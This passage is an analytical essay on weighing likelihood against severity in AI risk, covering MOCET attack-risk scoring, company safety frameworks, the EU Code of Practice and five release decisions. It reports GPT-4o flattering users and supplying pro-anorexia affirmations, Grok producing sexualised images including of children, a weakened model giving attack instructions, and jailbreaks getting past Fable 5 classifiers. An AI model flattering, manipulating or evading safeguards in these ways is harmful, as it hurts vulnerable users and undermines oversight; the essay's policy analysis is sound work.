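Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but argue that publishing them is still useful because experts can pinpoint where they disagree. The benchmarks may also need frequent replacement. Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench as an indicator in 2026 because models already solved about 93 percent of it, so it could barely distinguish between the best models.

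Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, calculated risk scores for chemical and biological attacks. They asked a small open model with weakened safeguards for instructions, then estimated the chance that each step would work by comparing it with similar material whose accuracy they knew. They multiplied these chances to get the probability that the whole plan would succeed, then multiplied that by the average number of casualties in past attacks to get a score per attempt. Finally, they multiplied this score by 30 attempts a year, based on the number of US mass murders in 2017.

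| | Sarin | Anthrax |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of success | 0.82% | 1.18% |
| Average casualties in past attacks | 2,315 | 49.6 |
| Expected casualties per attempt | 18.94 | 0.58 |
| Expected casualties a year | 568 | 17.5 |
| Chance of success according to two human experts | 0.5% | 16.5% |

Sarin scores about 33 times as high as anthrax with the automated estimates, but would score only about 1.4 times as high with the human estimates. The yearly figures are even less certain because they assume as many attempts as mass murders. Kim and Potluri list only five major sarin attacks since 1975. They also subtract no baseline, so their scores do not measure how much harm the AI model adds.

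Kim and Potluri calculate that when differences of about 10 percent between the steps' probabilities cancel out around the average, they change the final score by only about 1 percent. But if each of 20 steps were 10 percent less likely than estimated, the overall estimate would be about eight times too high. Kim and Potluri describe their scores as order-of-magnitude estimates, but the human ratings for anthrax differ from the automated ones by a factor of 14.

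### What companies and the EU have adopted

Companies have adopted little of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies on whether they define a risk tolerance, the maximum risk they will accept. It used frameworks from before Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026.

| Company | Tolerance in words | Partly in numbers | Probability and severity both in numbers |
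|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere, Google DeepMind, Naver, NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI received 10 percent for putting numbers on severe harm. xAI also gave numbers (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage) but received no credit in the same column, so the difference between 0 and 10 percent means little. The zeros in the last column are more informative, because no company had stated a maximum probability for a harm of a given size. OpenAI's newer Governance Framework does not state one either.

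SaferAI, which produced the assessment, also helped develop the method Murray and colleagues used, so the assessment favours quantified limits. It scores what companies have published. A company might use numerical limits internally, but outsiders could not hold the company to limits it had not published.

EU law requires companies to consider probability but does not set a maximum. Koessler and colleagues note that under the AI Act, measures against the most serious risks from general-purpose models should "take into consideration their severity and probability". Companies can show that they comply by signing the EU's Code of Practice, which requires them to give regulators a safety framework.

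Companies that follow the safety chapter of the Code, published in July 2025, have to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They may use numbers, words or a mixture, so a company can call a harm "unlikely" without giving a figure. For the main risks, they also have to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Adding risk estimates to the tiers is optional, so a company can follow the Code without stating the level of risk that its capability thresholds are meant to prevent.

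Anterola and colleagues see the Code as one possible way to enforce common thresholds across companies. California's current law could not do this, because it penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, not for exceeding a shared limit.

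## Five release decisions and what they measured

No company has published a numerical limit that would show how it weighs likelihood against severity, but decisions about particular products give some evidence. Each of the five cases below is an example of confusion, deliberate choice, or mismeasurement. A company confuses the two quantities if it treats a measure of one as a measure of the other, for instance by assuming that a harm is mild because it is rare. It makes a deliberate choice if it knows that both matter but bases its decision on only one. It mismeasures if its tests miss the harm, leaving it with no good estimate of either.

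### Suicidal conversations with ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI called such conversations "extremely rare".

OpenAI did not give the number of users in its post. The Decoder calculated that, with roughly 800 million weekly users, 0.15 percent is 1.2 million people and 0.07 percent is 560,000. The Australian Psychological Society quoted the same totals alongside the phrase "extremely rare", in an article that also covered a family's allegation that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide.

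Neither number measures harm. Someone who tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts may have had them anyway, and a good answer could help. To estimate the harm, OpenAI would also need to know how often ChatGPT answers badly and how often a bad answer makes things worse. For real traffic, it reported only a relative improvement, estimating that its latest model and safeguards had cut the rate of answers that fell short of its standards by 65 percent. If each of the 1.2 million people had one such conversation a week, a drop from 10 percent to 3.5 percent would still leave 42,000 people a week with a poor answer, while a drop from 1 percent to 0.35 percent would leave 4,200.

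OpenAI did give absolute rates for a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, in which the share of acceptable answers rose from 77 to 91 percent. But it had picked conversations that models tend to handle badly, so the remaining 9 percent is not the failure rate in real use.

The 0.15 percent is uncertain too. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms from its detection system to catch enough real cases. If, for example, only 0.1 percent of users showed the signs and the system wrongly flagged another 0.05 percent, the true total would be 800,000 people, and the other 400,000 of the 1.2 million would be false alarms.

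OpenAI used both likelihood and severity to set priorities. It wrote that it had begun its work on severe symptoms with psychosis and mania because they are "relatively common" among mental health emergencies and very serious when they happen. It mentioned rarity mainly to explain why the figures are hard to measure, and its actions don't suggest that it treated a rare harm as a minor one. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) had reported in September that the company was starting to send conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which follow its safety guidelines more consistently.

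OpenAI deliberately acted on a rare harm because it is severe. Separating likelihood from severity would probably not have changed the safeguards. Publishing the number of people next to the percentage would have shown readers the scale more clearly.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes one of the worse examples, first reported by Bloomberg. A user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

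Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's tests of its skills and general behaviour, and a small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers about subjects such as suicide. No test used in the launch decision measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users.

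User approval was a poor measure of this harm because someone who wants encouragement for a reckless decision may give a thumbs-up to the answer that hurts them. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train this update, and believes they probably made the model more agreeable.

A small trial can also miss rare cases. If one user in 10,000 got a seriously harmful answer each week, a week's trial with 10,000 users might well contain no such case. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly users, and the same rate among them would mean 50,000 cases a week.

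Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning for OpenAI to deploy a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones it wanted. He noted that OpenAI's own rules for its models had an entire section against flattery. OpenAI agreed that the launch was "the wrong call". In OpenAI's defence, some testers had been more worried about tone and style, none had explicitly flagged flattery, and a company that stopped every launch over a vague complaint would release few updates.

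The error was in measurement. OpenAI had no estimate of the likelihood or severity of harmful flattery, so it had not concluded that either was low. A form with separate boxes for the two could have helped only by showing that both were empty. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and trial users are happy.

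### Grok's sexualised images

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, lets people edit photographs on the social network X. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, it produced a very large number of sexualised images of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, analysed a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images in the sample, or 65 percent, were sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that an estimated 23,000 of the 3 million showed children.

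These figures are better evidence of frequency than of severity. CCDH counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. It did not look at the original photos or establish whether anyone had consented, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes. An adult's edited holiday picture and a sexual image of a child therefore each count once in the total. The estimate for children rests on about 100 images in the sample, so random sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and even the low end is a very large number of severe harms.

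X first treated the problem as misconduct by users. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that after nearly a week of criticism, X warned people that they could lose their accounts or face legal consequences for generating illegal content. Nolan (2026) reported that on 9 January, Grok restricted image generation and editing to paying subscribers. Several days later, X announced that it had blocked all users, including paying subscribers, from using the Grok account to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. According to DW, it also blocked the generation of such images in places where they are illegal.

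Each measure addressed a different part of the risk. Punishing users might deter some of them, but it happens after the image is made. Restricting access to subscribers reduced exposure but did not make the remaining images less harmful. The later block made one kind of image less likely. Blocking by location follows the law where the user is, which may differ from the law where the person pictured lives.

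A critic could argue that xAI overlooked the problem because its risk framework focused on catastrophes. The outside assessment of company frameworks found that xAI defined severe harm as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. One fake image falls far below both thresholds, but three million might reach the damage figure if their harms were added together. An EU court awarded €400 for an unlawful transfer of personal data. At that rate, the images would amount to €1.2 billion in damage, assuming all of them were made without consent. The total would not matter if the threshold applied only to single incidents, as it does under California's law.

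A company can set a high threshold for catastrophes and have separate rules for other harms, so xAI's threshold does not show that it confused frequency with severity. X already had rules against illegal content. By early January, the public could see that the images were common and that some showed children. X responded by threatening users before it restricted Grok. The delay from then on looks like a deliberate choice about who should prevent the harm. The launch is harder to classify because the figures come from outsiders and cover only what happened afterwards.

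Separating likelihood from severity would have made little difference by then. The harm was frequent enough to meet a likelihood threshold, and sexual images of children are severe enough to meet any severity threshold not limited to catastrophes.

### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that generated text, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam. It considered these harms severe but had little evidence of how likely they were. It released larger versions in stages, and when it published the full model in November, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

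Digital Citizen's *What Is Anthropic's Claude Mythos* recalls that many people thought the decision overcautious at the time. OpenAI's later report partly supports them, but it is not conclusive because people had mostly had access to weaker versions. Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed, since it is hard to prove that a model wrote a given text. The delay itself may have prevented misuse, although there is no evidence that it did.

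OpenAI distinguished likelihood from severity, and deliberately let the possibility of severe harm decide the release while the likelihood was unknown. Releasing the model in stages gave it time to look for misuse. If OpenAI had listed the two separately, it would have had to leave the likelihood blank, and the decision would have depended on whether a few months of information and preparation justified making researchers and others wait for the full model.

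### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made a similar choice in April 2026, with much more evidence of what its model could do. It gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It warned that if such abilities spread, the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

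This evidence was mostly about capability. The model solved every challenge that Anthropic ran from the Cybench hacking benchmark. An outside tester found that an early version could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than 10 hours, but it failed a simulated attack on industrial equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date isolated environment. These tests could not measure how many people would try to misuse the model or how often they would succeed against real targets.

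Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets its usual threshold for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence. In the model's system card, a safety document, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low and that the policy did not require the restriction. Anthropic restricted the model because of cyberattacks that could be very damaging without being that severe.

The system card also treats likelihood and severity separately when it discusses the model's behaviour. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to a skilled mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients on more dangerous climbs.

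#### The dispute over how dangerous it was

Critics questioned the evidence and Anthropic's motives. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a sceptic who found the claims "overhyped" and objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model themselves. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the AI researcher Yann LeCun called the reaction "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results.

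Government testing gave each side some support. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, called the model a step up from earlier ones. But Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence, distinguished finding flaws in software from developing exploits, which are working attacks that use those flaws. The debate had often treated the two skills as one. At developing exploits, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90 percent interval, 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some people had seen little difference between the two models because they compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview or used tests on which both models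 scored near the maximum.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Reports of serious flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they searched harder. In curl, a heavily checked program, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

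This supports the restriction more than the critics' accounts suggest, because Anthropic worried more about the model exploiting flaws than finding them. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that the model's ability to develop exploits and combine them into complete attacks was a primary reason for the limited release. The distinction also matters for likelihood. Just Security notes that attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered flaws, and that exploiting them takes experts a lot of time. A model that does this work in minutes or hours could raise that percentage, so the historical rate is a poor guide to how many flaws attackers would have exploited after an open release.

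#### The general release in June

On 9 June, nine weeks after the restricted release, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasted this with the company's earlier position that no existing safeguards were sufficient. A critic might conclude that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger in April.

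Anthropic says the safeguards had changed. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing the model because it had more confidence in its safeguards. In April, Anthropic had said it wanted to offer such models widely once it could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. Fable 5 came with classifiers that passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. According to Anthropic, this affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Outside testers in a bug bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round the safeguards for a wide range of dangerous requests. The UK institute, however, had made progress towards one.

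The two decisions are therefore consistent. The underlying model was no less capable in June, and far more people could use it, but the classifiers were meant to make each attempt at misuse much less likely to succeed. Anthropic relied mainly on limiting access in April and on classifiers in June. Anterola and colleagues roughly estimate that restricting Mythos Preview to vetted customers would cut the added harm from about $68 billion a year to $0.3 billion, so an expected-harm rule could also have justified the April restriction.

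The US government soon disagreed that the safeguards were good enough. It restricted foreign access on 12 June after a report that researchers had got round the safeguards, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. By this account, a safeguard had failed but the failure added little harm. The government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

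Anthropic then proposed a common "severity" score for jailbreaks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives four criteria for the score. Two concern how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do. The other two are how easily someone could find the jailbreak and how easily someone could turn it into an attack. Those two affect likelihood, so the score measures risk rather than severity alone.

In April, Anthropic deliberately acted on the model's capability and the possible severity of attacks, without an estimate of how often attacks would happen. Assessing likelihood and severity separately would probably not have changed the decision, but it would have made clearer that Anthropic had strong evidence of what the model could do and only a general argument about how attackers would use it.

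### The pattern across the five cases

| Case | Main gap in the evidence | Class | Would separating likelihood and severity have changed the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal conversations | How often poor answers occur and cause harm | Deliberate choice | Probably not, but it would have improved the announcement |
| GPT-4o update | Any test for flattery | Mismeasurement | Only by revealing that nobody had tested for it |
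| Grok's images | Consent, and how severe each image was | Deliberate choice once the problem was public | Probably not |
| GPT-2 | How likely misuse was | Deliberate choice | Probably not |
| Mythos Preview | How many attackers would try and succeed | Deliberate choice | Probably not |

There is no good evidence in any of the five cases that a company made its decision by mistaking likelihood for severity. Companies came closest to confusing the two when they described their measurements. OpenAI called conversations rare without saying how many people had them, and Anthropic used the name "severity" for a score that includes likelihood. Both descriptions could mislead readers, but neither explains the decision it accompanied.

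More often, the weakness was that companies could not link what they measured to the harm itself. OpenAI knew how many users showed signs of suicidal intent, but its published figures did not show how many had been hurt by ChatGPT. It also knew that people liked the GPT-4o update, but not how the flattery affected them. Anthropic's tests showed what Mythos Preview could do, but Anthropic did not know what attackers would do with it. Better definitions of likelihood and severity would not have supplied these facts.

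The timing of the decisions also differed. OpenAI restricted GPT-2 and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in advance because they feared large-scale misuse. The Grok images and the GPT-4o update harmed people one at a time, and the companies restricted or withdrew them only after the public had used them. Five well-known cases can't establish a general rule, and a launch that a company quietly cancelled over a common harm would be less likely to become well known. But one would expect this difference if companies prepare most carefully for catastrophes and leave more frequent harms to be discovered in use.
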